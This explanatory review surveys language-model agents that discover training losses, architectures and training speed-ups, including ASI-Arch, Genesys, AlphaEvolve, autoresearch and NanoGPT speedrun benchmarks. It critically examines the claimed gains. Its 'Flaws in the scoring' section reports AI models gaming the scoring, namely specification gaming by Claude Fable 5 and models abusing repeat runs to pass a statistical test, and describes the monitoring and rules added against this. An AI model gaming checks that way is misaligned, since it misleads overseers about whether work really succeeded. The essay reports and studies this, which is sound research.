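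A language model can propose readable rules directly. Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, did this for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The usual loss depends on one number, $\rho$, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Lu and colleagues asked a language model to write a new loss as code, trained with it, reported the score and asked for another. The best result, DiscoPOP, blends two known losses:

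$$L(\rho) = \big(1-\sigma(\rho)\big)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big) + \sigma(\rho)\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad \beta = 0.05$$

Here $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $\rho$ increases. The first loss is the standard one, and the blend shifts to the second once the model favours the preferred answer.

Because this is a formula, anyone can check how it behaves. Training starts at $\rho = 0$, where the loss is 0.847. The loss is 0.874 at $\rho = 2$ and 0.787 at $\rho = -2$, so it initially pushes the model towards the worse answer. A human designer would probably not choose this. Lu and colleagues still report state-of-the-art results that carried over to new tasks, so either this oddity helps or the training gets past it.

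### Is reinforcement learning easier to improve?

DiscoRL's record looks much better than Lion's, and there are good reasons to expect more room for improvement in reinforcement learning. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point out that reinforcement learning often uses algorithms that come from other kinds of machine learning and suit it poorly. A discovered rule can also change more, because DiscoRL determines what the player should learn to predict, while an optimiser has to take the loss as given.

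But VeLO is DiscoRL's real counterpart in supervised training, where every example comes with the right answer. Both are networks that learned from many tasks, and VeLO also did very well on tasks like those in its meta-training, so DiscoRL's Atari score alone does not set it apart. The two differ in how they handle new conditions. VeLO failed on large models and long runs, whereas Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL still worked with much larger game-playing networks and more data than were used during discovery. Game-playing networks are usually far smaller than the language models on which VeLO failed, though, so DiscoRL has not faced as hard a test of scale.

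Researchers have also scrutinised DiscoRL less than Lion. Lion's advantage mostly disappeared once other researchers tuned its rivals, and DiscoRL's might shrink in the same way. Follow-up work has mainly addressed other questions. Gaspard changed the training environments, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes tests of Disco103 with a teammate that is also learning.

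Rules that people can read may even be harder to find in reinforcement learning. Goldie and colleagues note that the search for Lion evaluated about 30,000 programs in a single run, and that in reinforcement learning each evaluation usually requires computationally intensive simulated play. They left direct program search out of their experiments for this reason, and because programs with different structures are hard to run in parallel on one graphics processor.

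## Can language-model agents invent better architectures?

Language-model agents can write working architectures that go beyond any fixed list of options, and some of these beat well-known human designs of the same modest size. The gains so far are small, and most of the new designs recombine published ideas. Agents tend to make their best progress early in a search. After that, ordinary search methods can often find improvements that the language model misses.

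### Writing code instead of picking from a list

A controller like Zoph and Le's chooses from a fixed list of options, so nearly every network it proposes runs. A language-model agent writes the network as a program, so it can introduce operations that aren't on any list. But most of the programs it could write are useless, and a few score well only because of a bug.

Genesys, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, relies on extensive checking to produce working designs. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes how one language model proposes a change to an existing design, another reviews the proposal, and others plan and write the code. Ordinary software then checks that the program runs, that it trains normally, and that no token receives information from later ones. In a test on 100 proposals, 92% led to valid designs. Without the software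 checks this fell to 30%, and simply asking a model for the whole program worked about 6% of the time.

Genesys also writes a design one unit at a time and keeps each unit once it passes its checks. Suppose a design has ten units and the model gets each one right half the time. Writing the whole design at once would take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attempts on average to get all ten right, while working unit by unit would take 20 shorter attempts. The measured benefit was smaller than this. When the models wrote each design in one piece, with the same checks and retries, 73% of designs were still valid.

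### Linear attention and DeltaNet

The best-known system of this kind, ASI-Arch, looked for new forms of linear attention. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention avoids this by keeping its running summary of the text in a matrix $S$ of fixed size, which serves as its memory. From each token, the layer computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$, and then

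$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The first equation stores the value under its key. The second computes the output $o_t$ from the values stored under keys similar to the query. The work per token stays the same however long the text is, but the memory fills up because the layer only adds to it.

DeltaNet, a human design, first looks up what the memory already holds and stores only the correction:

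$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Here $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value the memory currently returns for the key, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of the error to correct. Suppose the memory returns 3 for a key of length 1, and the new value for that key is 5. The memory will return 8 after a plain linear-attention update, but 5 after a DeltaNet update with $\beta_t = 1$.

### How ASI-Arch searches

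Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, which they revised in 2026, gave language models the code for DeltaNet and had them improve it. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the ten best designs so far and four more designs from the top 50 as examples. It adds notes from a library that summarises about 100 papers on linear attention.
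2. A language model rewrites the parent's code and explains the change.
3. Further checks reject ideas that are too close to earlier ones and code that breaks the rules.
4. The program trains a model with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. If the run crashes, a language model debugs the code.
5. A language model compares the result with those of similar designs and writes down lessons for later rounds.

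A design's score is the average of its improvement in loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of its novelty, elegance and efficiency. A sigmoid function flattens the first two, so very large improvements count for little more than moderate ones. As designs got better, the language model's rating therefore had more influence on which ones became parents.

Xu and colleagues also guarded against leaks like the one Sengupta found. Their program discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, though this rule would also discard a real improvement of that size. In a later stage, the program checks whether changing a token affects earlier ones.

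### What the 105 discoveries amount to

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments at 20 million parameters, and 1,350 designs scored above DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and kept 105, which they call state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The accuracies below are averages over eight benchmarks that had guided the search and six that had not. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and lower is better.

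| 1.3-billion-parameter model | Search benchmarks | New benchmarks | All 14 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| ASI-Arch, best of five | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| ASI-Arch, average of five | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 | 16.18 |

The main claim is that the best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's margin of 0.34. This compares the best of five designs with a single human one. Mamba2 was also not built to improve on DeltaNet, so its margin is a poor measure of what people can achieve on the same task. The five designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that guided the search but only 0.29 on the new ones, so some of the larger gain is probably specific to the search benchmarks.

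Gated DeltaNet, a published human-designed improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet in this test. At 340 million parameters, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, it had scored 0.94 points higher. Most of the deficit at the larger size comes from a single benchmark of yes-or-no questions. If the order of two human designs can reverse by this much, a lead of 0.97 points in average accuracy is weak evidence that one architecture is better than another.

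Perplexity is stronger evidence for ASI-Arch. It ranks the three human designs more plausibly, with Gated DeltaNet ahead of DeltaNet, and all five agent-written designs match or beat Mamba2. The best one's perplexity of 15.77 corresponds to a loss about 0.075 nats below DeltaNet's, compared with 0.020 for Mamba2, so the agents did find designs that learn more from the same amount of text.

But these designs need more computation per token. DeltaNet trained on 5,063 tokens a second, and the five new designs on 3,426 to 4,168. The new designs also used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory and took nearly twice as long to process an input text. In the time needed to train one of them, DeltaNet could train on 21% to 48% more tokens, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether that would close the gap. The researchers note that the agents design the mechanism but not the low-level code that makes it fast,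 so better code might recover some of the lost speed.

The count of 105 kept designs also doesn't show by itself that the designs improved during the search. Xu and colleagues plot the running total of kept designs against the number of experiments, get a nearly straight line, and conclude that breakthroughs grow steadily with compute. But about 6% of experiments produced a kept design. If every experiment had a 6% chance of meeting a fixed standard, the total would grow in a straight line even if the designs never got better. As a separate measure of quality, Xu and colleagues report that the average loss and benchmark scores of the 50 best designs kept improving, but the 50 best of 1,700 attempts would normally be better than the 50 best of 900 even with no learning.

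The test was also not very demanding. The 340-million-parameter models trained on a billion tokens, about three per parameter. The design with the best benchmark score at 20 million parameters ranked slightly below the middle of the 105 designs tested at 340 million, and the top design at 340 million had been unremarkable at 20 million.

### Where the ideas came from

The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, sends each token through DeltaNet's memory and through short convolutions that cover only nearby tokens. Each path has its own gate, which controls how much of that path's output is used, so the memory and the convolutions can both be at 90%. Designs that weight paths with a softmax can't do this, because raising one weight lowers the others. The other four finalists also use parallel paths and gates.

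Humans invented gates, convolutions and DeltaNet's memory. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of every component in all 1,773 designs. It attributed 51.7% of components to the library of human papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 kept designs, the original share was only 6.6%, while the share from experiments rose to 44.8%. A language model's judgment of originality is not very reliable, but the designs themselves support its classification. Most of the 105 have "Gate", "Router" or "Fusion" in their names, and a few have the same name and a similar structure.

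Xu and colleagues argue that relying on proven parts is desirable in such a specialised field. This is a fair point, since people work the same way. SwiGLU, for example, combines an existing activation function with an existing kind of gate. The shift towards lessons from experiments also suggests that the agents did more than copy papers. Still, the search is stronger evidence of skill at recombining ideas than of invention.

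People also wrote the starting design and selected the papers. Selecting the papers may be the easiest part to automate. In a shorter test, Xu and colleagues had a language model assemble the library of papers, and the search reached a best score of 2.55 out of 3. Two runs with the human-selected library reached 2.52 and 2.43, so the results were about the same. People had still written most or all of the papers in the automated library.

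In another test, the system summarised its best designs as general rules and applied them to three other human-designed architectures. The rules helped GLA most, raising its score by 2.05 points, compared with 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. But GLA had started about two points behind the other two, and with the rules it still scored slightly below the unmodified HGRN2.

### The same search, reported again

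*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader version of the system. It reports the same counts and benchmark table for linear attention as ASI-Arch, so it is not an independent replication. It gives 100 billion training tokens for the largest models, while the ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion. The lower figure is probably right, because the steps and batch size listed for ASI-Arch work out to nearly 16 billion.

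*ASI-Evolve* adds an architecture result on predicting which drugs bind to which proteins. The agents started from DrugBAN, a human design, and tested over 100 variants. For drugs that were not in the training data, the chance that the model ranks a binding pair above a non-binding one rose from 79.2% to 86.1%. This is a large gain, but DrugBAN was the only human design in that comparison. On one of the ordinary test sets, where the comparison included other human designs, one called ColdStartCPI scored 93.4% and the evolved design scored 89.7%.

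Besides working on architecture, the system wrote rules for cleaning training data that raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on 18 benchmarks from 40.2 to 44.1. Nearly 90% of that gain came from four multiple-choice tests on which the original model had scored close to random guessing.

### Genesys against its own starting points

Genesys searched more widely than ASI-Arch. It started from five human designs, including the GPT-style Transformer and Mamba2, and could change or combine any of their units. Cheng and colleagues saved computing by training about 1,000 designs at 14 million parameters, fewer at each larger size, and only five at 350 million.

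Genesys also has better controls than ASI-Arch. Cheng and colleagues ran it for 300 designs with different parts of the system removed and measured how much the average score of a group of recent designs improved.

| Version of Genesys | Improvement after 300 designs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 4.10% |
| Without access to papers | 3.37% |
| Without results of experiments | 2.20% |
| Always starting from the five human designs | 0.01% |

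The agents therefore got better by building on their own earlier designs, and test results helped more than access to papers. The language model would have learned much of what is in the papers during training, so the second row may understate the value of access to them. The full system's improvement reached 7.13% after 1,000 designs.

Despite this progress, the final designs did not clearly outperform the human ones. At 350 million parameters, the best new design, a Transformer with a gated form of attention, averaged 61.81% on nine benchmarks, essentially tied with the ordinary GPT-style model at 61.78%. The other four new designs scored lower than the three best human ones, and the five new designs averaged 60.2%, compared with 60.8% for the five human ones.

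Cheng and colleagues report that their designs beat the human ones on six of the nine benchmarks. But those six wins are spread over all five new designs, and no design won more than two. If all ten models, five old and five new, were of similar quality, we would expect the new ones to win about half the benchmarks by luck.

### Arranging layers and writing new ones

Pepe and colleagues, at Meta, gave agents two separate tasks, arranging known parts and writing new ones. In AIRA-Compose, eleven agents had 24 hours to arrange existing types of layer, as *Composer* does with a conventional search. The agents tested their arrangements in models with millions of parameters, and the researchers scaled up the best. This produced 14 architectures, some with only Transformer layers and others with Mamba layers too. At 1 billion parameters, the best Transformer-only architecture improved accuracy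 over Llama 3.2 by 2.4%, and the best with Mamba layers improved it by 3.8%.

Pepe and colleagues also report that one of the Transformer designs improved with scale 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than the best Transformer that Composer found. These figures imply that Composer's design improved about 10% more slowly than Llama 3.2, even though Composer's designs had beaten Llama 3.2 at 1 billion parameters. An architecture that performs better at one size can therefore be the worse choice for a much larger model. The new designs perform well at a given size and also improve quickly with scale, but only up to 3 billion parameters.

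In AIRA-Design, twenty agents had to write new attention mechanisms for long texts. On two tasks from Long Range Arena, a long-text benchmark, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results, which is impressive for code written without human help. They did better on a separate test of training scripts, where one agent beat the best published score. Agents beat human baselines when they arranged existing layers but fell short when they had to write a new mechanism. The baselines also differ, since Llama 3.2 was not designed to get the best possible score at 1 billion parameters, while the best Long Range Arena results come from designs specialised for such tasks.

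### Fast progress, then a stall

AgentNAS, from Jeong and colleagues, is the most useful of these systems for finding out what the language model contributes, because it separates the model's work from the search. In the first phase, a language model proposes networks with their training recipes and uses the results to propose more, for up to 160 tests. Regularised evolution then searches the space that the model builds around its best network, using up to 160 more tests.

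The full system beat every published rival on 11 of 17 varied tasks, and the network the language model designed had already done so on 10. On seven of the tasks, the model was given the data but not told what it represented, and it correctly identified the subject of only one, the chess task. Its success on these blind tasks is therefore hard to explain as remembering a published answer.

Better training recipes explain some of AgentNAS's lead, as they did for EfficientNet. On the tiled photographs, AgentNAS had an error of 8.5%, against 37.2% for evolution in the einspace search space. When the AgentNAS network was retrained with einspace's recipe, its error was 18.0%, so about two thirds of the lead came from the architecture. On images projected onto a sphere, only about a quarter of the lead came from the architecture by the same test. On muscle signals and fluid flow, einspace's network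 did better when both networks used einspace's recipe.

Jeong and colleagues ran the whole process ten times on six tasks to see what the final search adds.

| Average error over ten runs | Language model only | Search added |
|---|---|---|
| Images on a sphere | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| Tiled photographs | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Chess results | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| Muscle signals | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Language identification | 1.6% | 2.1% |
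| Fluid flow | 0.57% | 0.66% |

Search produced a statistically significant gain on the first three tasks but not on the others. It could make results worse because Jeong and colleagues always report the best network the search found, even when the language model's original was better. A user could keep the original, but would not always know to do so. On muscle signals and language identification, the searched networks typically did better than the originals on the validation data used to choose them, but worse on the test data.

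The search got extra tests in the table, so we can't tell from it whether the language model would have done as well with the same number. Jeong and colleagues also ran three language models until they stopped improving, then compared asking the model for more proposals with switching to search. With equal budgets, switching did better on several combinations of task and model. The models improved quickly at first and then stalled. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model makes each proposal almost afresh, while evolutionary search systematically tries different combinations of parts.

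The chess task shows the kind of change that search makes. One language model had designed a network with a separate gated branch for each type of piece, and search replaced those gates with a single one where the branches meet. Another model had proposed a general-purpose Transformer, and search added small convolutions over neighbouring squares.

### A preference for familiar designs

On the fluid-flow task, all three language models began with a Fourier neural operator, a kind of network that people had designed for equations like these. It works by splitting the data into waves of different frequencies. This starting point had a lower error than the expert design in the benchmark, but it also limited the later search. When one model turned its network into a search space, every option for the main layers mixed the data in the same way as the original, so the evolutionary search had no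 useful alternatives. Another model included a simpler kind of layer in its search space, and that search found an improvement.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of architectures a search has to test. Yoshimura and colleagues list published results on NAS-Bench-201, where a language-model method called GENIUS reached 93.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after testing 10 architectures. After testing 500 each, random search did slightly worse and regularised evolution slightly better. The benchmark's published results may have helped the language model.

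Developers have tried to push models away from their favourite patterns. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) instructs its language model to propose several clearly distinct designs and to consider removing parts as well as adding them. Yoshimura and colleagues doubt that a language model should control the search at all. Their system, LLMasTool, gives most of the decisions to an ordinary program:

1. The program collects reusable modules from existing PyTorch code, without using a language model.
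2. It chooses the type of change, such as swapping, inserting or deleting a module, and favours types that have often improved accuracy before.
3. It decides how far to follow the language model's preferences. Some instructions ask for the model's best guess, others ask it to go against its usual knowledge, and others leave it little choice.
4. It picks the modules and the places to change.
5. The language model fills in the remaining details so that the network runs.

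To make the second choice, the program keeps a running estimate of how likely each type of change is to succeed. If one type has worked 3 times in 10 and another once in 10, it usually picks the first but sometimes tries the second, in case the lower success rate was bad luck. It also makes some choices completely at random, because the most useful type of change may differ later in the search.

Yoshimura and colleagues report that relying less on the language model can lead to better architectures. Their system, LLMasTool, beat earlier methods by 0.69 points on CIFAR-10, 1.83 on CIFAR-100 and 2.68 on the small ImageNet task. Other methods had already matched the best CIFAR-10 cell in NAS-Bench-201, so LLMasTool could only improve on CIFAR-10 by going beyond that benchmark's fixed list of operations. It could do this because it can take modules from any PyTorch code. The system explores more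 widely than a language model's first guesses, but it still builds with parts written mostly by people.

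## Can language-model agents make AI training faster?

Agents can make training faster when the task is well defined and a program can score the result. They have sped up low-level routines, corrected settings and combined optimisers, mostly without changing the basic design of the model. The gains range from a 1% cut in the training time of Google's Gemini models to a 52-fold speed-up in a small test at Anthropic. The largest gains depend on starting code that could be improved a lot, so they are a poor guide to how much time an agent would save on a leading model.

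### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that improves programs by evolution, as the search for Lion did, but with a language model making the edits. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a script that tests and scores any version of the program.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its pool and puts them in a prompt.
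3. Language models propose changes. The fast Gemini Flash supplies many ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies more considered ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The new programs join the pool, and their scores influence which ones appear in later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The search that found Lion changed code at random, whereas a language model can make coherent changes to several lines at once.

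AlphaEvolve's main result for training was a faster kernel, a low-level routine that runs directly on the chip. The kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into smaller pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Dividing the matrices differently doesn't change the answer, apart from rounding, so this kind of improvement avoids most of the doubts about model quality that a new architecture raises.

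### Why 23% became 1%

Suppose a routine takes up a share $p$ of a training run, and an agent makes it $s$ times as fast. The rest of the run takes as long as before, so

$$\frac{\text{new time}}{\text{old time}} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast saves $1 - 1/1.23 = 18.7\%$ of its own time. If that cut the whole run by 1%, the routine must have taken up about $0.01/0.187 = 5.3\%$ of the run. Making it faster still would soon stop helping:

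| Speed-up of the routine | Time saved on the whole run |
|---|---|
| 1.23× | 1.0% |
| 2× | 2.7% |
| 10× | 4.8% |
| No time at all | 5.3% |

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It also applies to AlphaEvolve's speed-up of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel. If attention took up a tenth of a training run, the full speed-up would shorten the run by about 2.5%.

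A 1% saving in training time is still valuable on a run the size of Gemini's, and ten separate 1% cuts would shorten a run by almost 10%. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

### Larger gains in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports much larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, made models that predict the forces between atoms about 4× faster to train and run. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips, and the next generation of chips includes one of the circuits it proposed.

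In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) add that Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. Klarna's engineers say it found deep architectural rewrites, so the doubling did not come only from faster low-level code.

These results come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve, and from its customers. Neither announcement describes how well optimised the original training code was. Google's engineers had presumably worked much harder on Gemini's kernels than most companies do on their training code, which would leave fewer improvements for an agent to find. The 2026 announcement gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

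### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. An agent edits a single file that contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop. Each version trains for exactly five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise discards it and tries something else.

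The score is the loss on held-out text, measured in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{average bytes per token}}$$

A loss of 3.0 nats with tokens that average 4.5 bytes gives 0.96 bits per byte. Dividing by token length matters because short tokens are easier to predict, so a model that used them would have a lower loss per token without being better. The agent can also trade speed against learning within the fixed five minutes, because a larger model learns more from each step but completes fewer steps.

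In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent found the changes on a model of depth 12, and they carried over to one of depth 24. The time to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

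An agent that tries 700 changes on a small model will keep some that appeared to help only by chance, and those would not make a larger model train faster. The 11% speedup on the larger model therefore suggests that some of the changes helped, but Karpathy applied all 20 together, so it does not show that each one did.

Some of the improvements corrected omissions in the original code. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and embeddings that had no regularisation to keep them from overfitting. A second round changed parts of the architecture. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* describes better ways of mixing in information from the previous token and of subtracting a signal from the middle layers. These changes brought the time down to 1.65 hours, 18%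 less than before the agent started. Earlier changes to the same code had cut the time from 3.04 hours in late January to 2.02, so the agent's gains were useful but smaller than the ones just before.

Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, also used the system and reported a 19% gain on an internal model after 37 experiments overnight. The AIRA-Design agent that beat the best published score for a training script did so on the autoresearch task, reaching 0.968 bits per byte. These scores are comparable only on the same hardware, because a faster chip can do more training in the five minutes allowed.

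Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had merely rediscovered automated machine learning, the field that includes architecture search. He replied that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. A language model can indeed express a wider range of changes, but the outer loop is the same, and autoresearch's version is cruder than regularised evolution because it follows a single line of changes. Jeong and colleagues' results also suggest that evolution can still find gains after a language model stalls.

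### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a better comparison between agents and people, because people have competed in it for years. In its main version, contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 graphics processors as fast as they can. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, the third of which introduced the Muon optimiser. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

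Most of the speed-up came from fairly ordinary changes. With help from a language model, METR rated how original the idea behind each record was, and found that shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5. Agents are well suited to contests where ordinary ideas produce most of the gains.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate, but notes that many recent human records look similar. Nobody has published how many failed attempts came before these records or how closely people directed the agents.

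Progress on the speedrun is now hard for people too. In a later note, METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

### Reproducing known improvements

Researchers at Meta turned the speedrun into a benchmark for agents. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the training script of one record and asked them to match the next, for 19 pairs of records. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

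$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

If one record took 10 minutes and the next took 8, an agent that gets the time down to 9 minutes scores 50%.

Without hints, every agent averaged less than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% when given pseudocode of the human change, and at most 46% when also given a description and a short paper. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it introduced bugs when it tried to implement complicated changes. The scores with hints are low given that the hints described the change, especially since the models may have seen some of the records in their training data.

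The agents did even worse when they had to build on their own work. Zhao and colleagues had o3-mini start from the first script and then continue from its own output. It recovered about 60% of the first human speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

### Newer agents on the optimiser track

The models in that study date from early 2025, and newer ones do much better on a related contest. In the speedrun's optimiser track, the architecture and data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser, its settings and the starting parameters. They try to reach the same loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible, regardless of how long each step takes.

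Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks. The better one, based on Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 training steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. But the agents relied heavily on other contestants' proposals, and Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times. When the staff required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

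Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, tested 18 models without internet access, starting them from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. By then the best human entry needed 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
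| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, while people had cut it by 21%. Its run was the longest, but it also led after 24 hours. The table shows the best of several runs for most models, and results vary a lot between runs, so small differences mean little.

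GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in the spring experiment but only to 3,234 in August. The spring experiment was much longer, which explains some of the difference, but other contestants' ideas probably explain much of it too.

None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, and that the best ones ran better experiments. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when the fault was a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three random seeds, retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Claude Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that each did harm alone but helped together. A system that keeps only changes that help on their own would miss these pairs.

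### Anthropic's test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

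A 52-fold speed-up is slightly less than three fourfold speed-ups in a row, since $4^3 = 64$. The human figure covers less than a working day, so it is not a limit on what people can do. The speedrun contestants took almost two years to reach 31×. Anthropic has published no figure for how far a person would get with more time.

The test runs on ordinary processors, not the specialised chips that companies use to train large models. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a real training speed-up. If Gemini's kernels had left that much room, AlphaEvolve would have saved far more than 1%. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. It shows that Claude got much better at this kind of work in under a year. It doesn't show how much this speeds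 up a whole company's research, since people still choose most of the problems.

### Flaws in the scoring

Some claimed speed-ups have come from flaws in the scoring. An agent that receives only a score may raise it without making training any faster, for example by exploiting a gap in the correctness checks. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 test of three models on a contest to train an image classifier quickly, reports that Claude Fable 5 set a record but also engaged in specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

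In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, some models abused the number of repeat runs to get past the statistical test. The August experiment therefore had stricter rules:

- Each claimed record needs eight full training runs, with random seeds that the agent cannot change.
- A separate program that the agent cannot edit checks the results.
- The average loss has to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, so that a recipe exactly at the target would pass by luck only about once in a thousand claims.
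- The agent works in a closed environment and can reach only the service that runs its language model.

Another language model checked every run hourly for cheating. It found none in hundreds of reports, and Prime Intellect eventually switched it off and checked the results in other ways.

An agent that submits many claims can still get one through by luck. If it submitted 100 different recipes that were all exactly at the target, the chance that at least one would pass is about 10%. Submitting that many would be slow because each claim needs eight full runs, but rerunning the final winner with new seeds would be a stronger check.

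## Do gains found on small models hold on large ones?

Gains found on small models often shrink on larger ones, and the best design at one size may not be the best at another. Most published changes to the Transformer gave no clear improvement when other researchers retested them. But Muon and SOAP still beat AdamW on models with 30 billion parameters.

### Why searches test small models

Automated design needs hundreds or thousands of training runs, too many to do at full size. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its parameters times its training tokens. Larger models usually get proportionally more text, so one full-size run takes about as much computing as 10,000 runs of a model with a hundredth of the parameters. ASI-Arch searched at 20 million parameters for this reason, and Karpathy's agent trained each version for five minutes.

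Such proxy tasks may also shorten training or use easier data. They usually measure loss, although users care about what the finished model can do. Any of these differences can change which design performs best.

### How a ranking can reverse

As the training compute $C$ grows, the loss of a well-tuned model tends to fall along a curve:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is a floor that comes from the text itself, since nobody could predict every next word. $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the design, and a design with a larger $\alpha$ improves faster as compute increases.

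Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.09 for an old design and 0.10 for a new one. On the small test model, the new design's loss above the floor is 2% higher, so a search would reject it. The two designs tie at about seven times the compute. At 1,000 times, the new design's loss above the floor is about 5% lower, and the old design would need 1.7 times as much compute to match it.

If two designs have the same $\alpha$, their order stays the same as compute grows, but their losses get closer. If a new optimiser gives a constant speed-up of 1.4×, again with an $\alpha$ of 0.09, it removes about 3% of the loss above the floor at every scale. For a small model 1.5 nats above the floor, that is 0.045 nats. With 1,000 times the compute, the model is about 0.8 nats above the floor and the optimiser's lead is 0.024 nats. This is small compared with the 0.7 nats by which the extra compute lowered the loss, but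 the optimiser still saves 29% of the training compute, which is worth far more on a large run.

### The luckiest of a hundred designs

Scores vary between runs, so when many equally good designs are each tested once, the one with the best score is the luckiest. The table shows how far above its true quality that design scores on average, based on the spread of 0.008 nats between repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter model.

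| Equally good designs tried | Lead from luck, in standard deviations | Lead from luck, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.026 |

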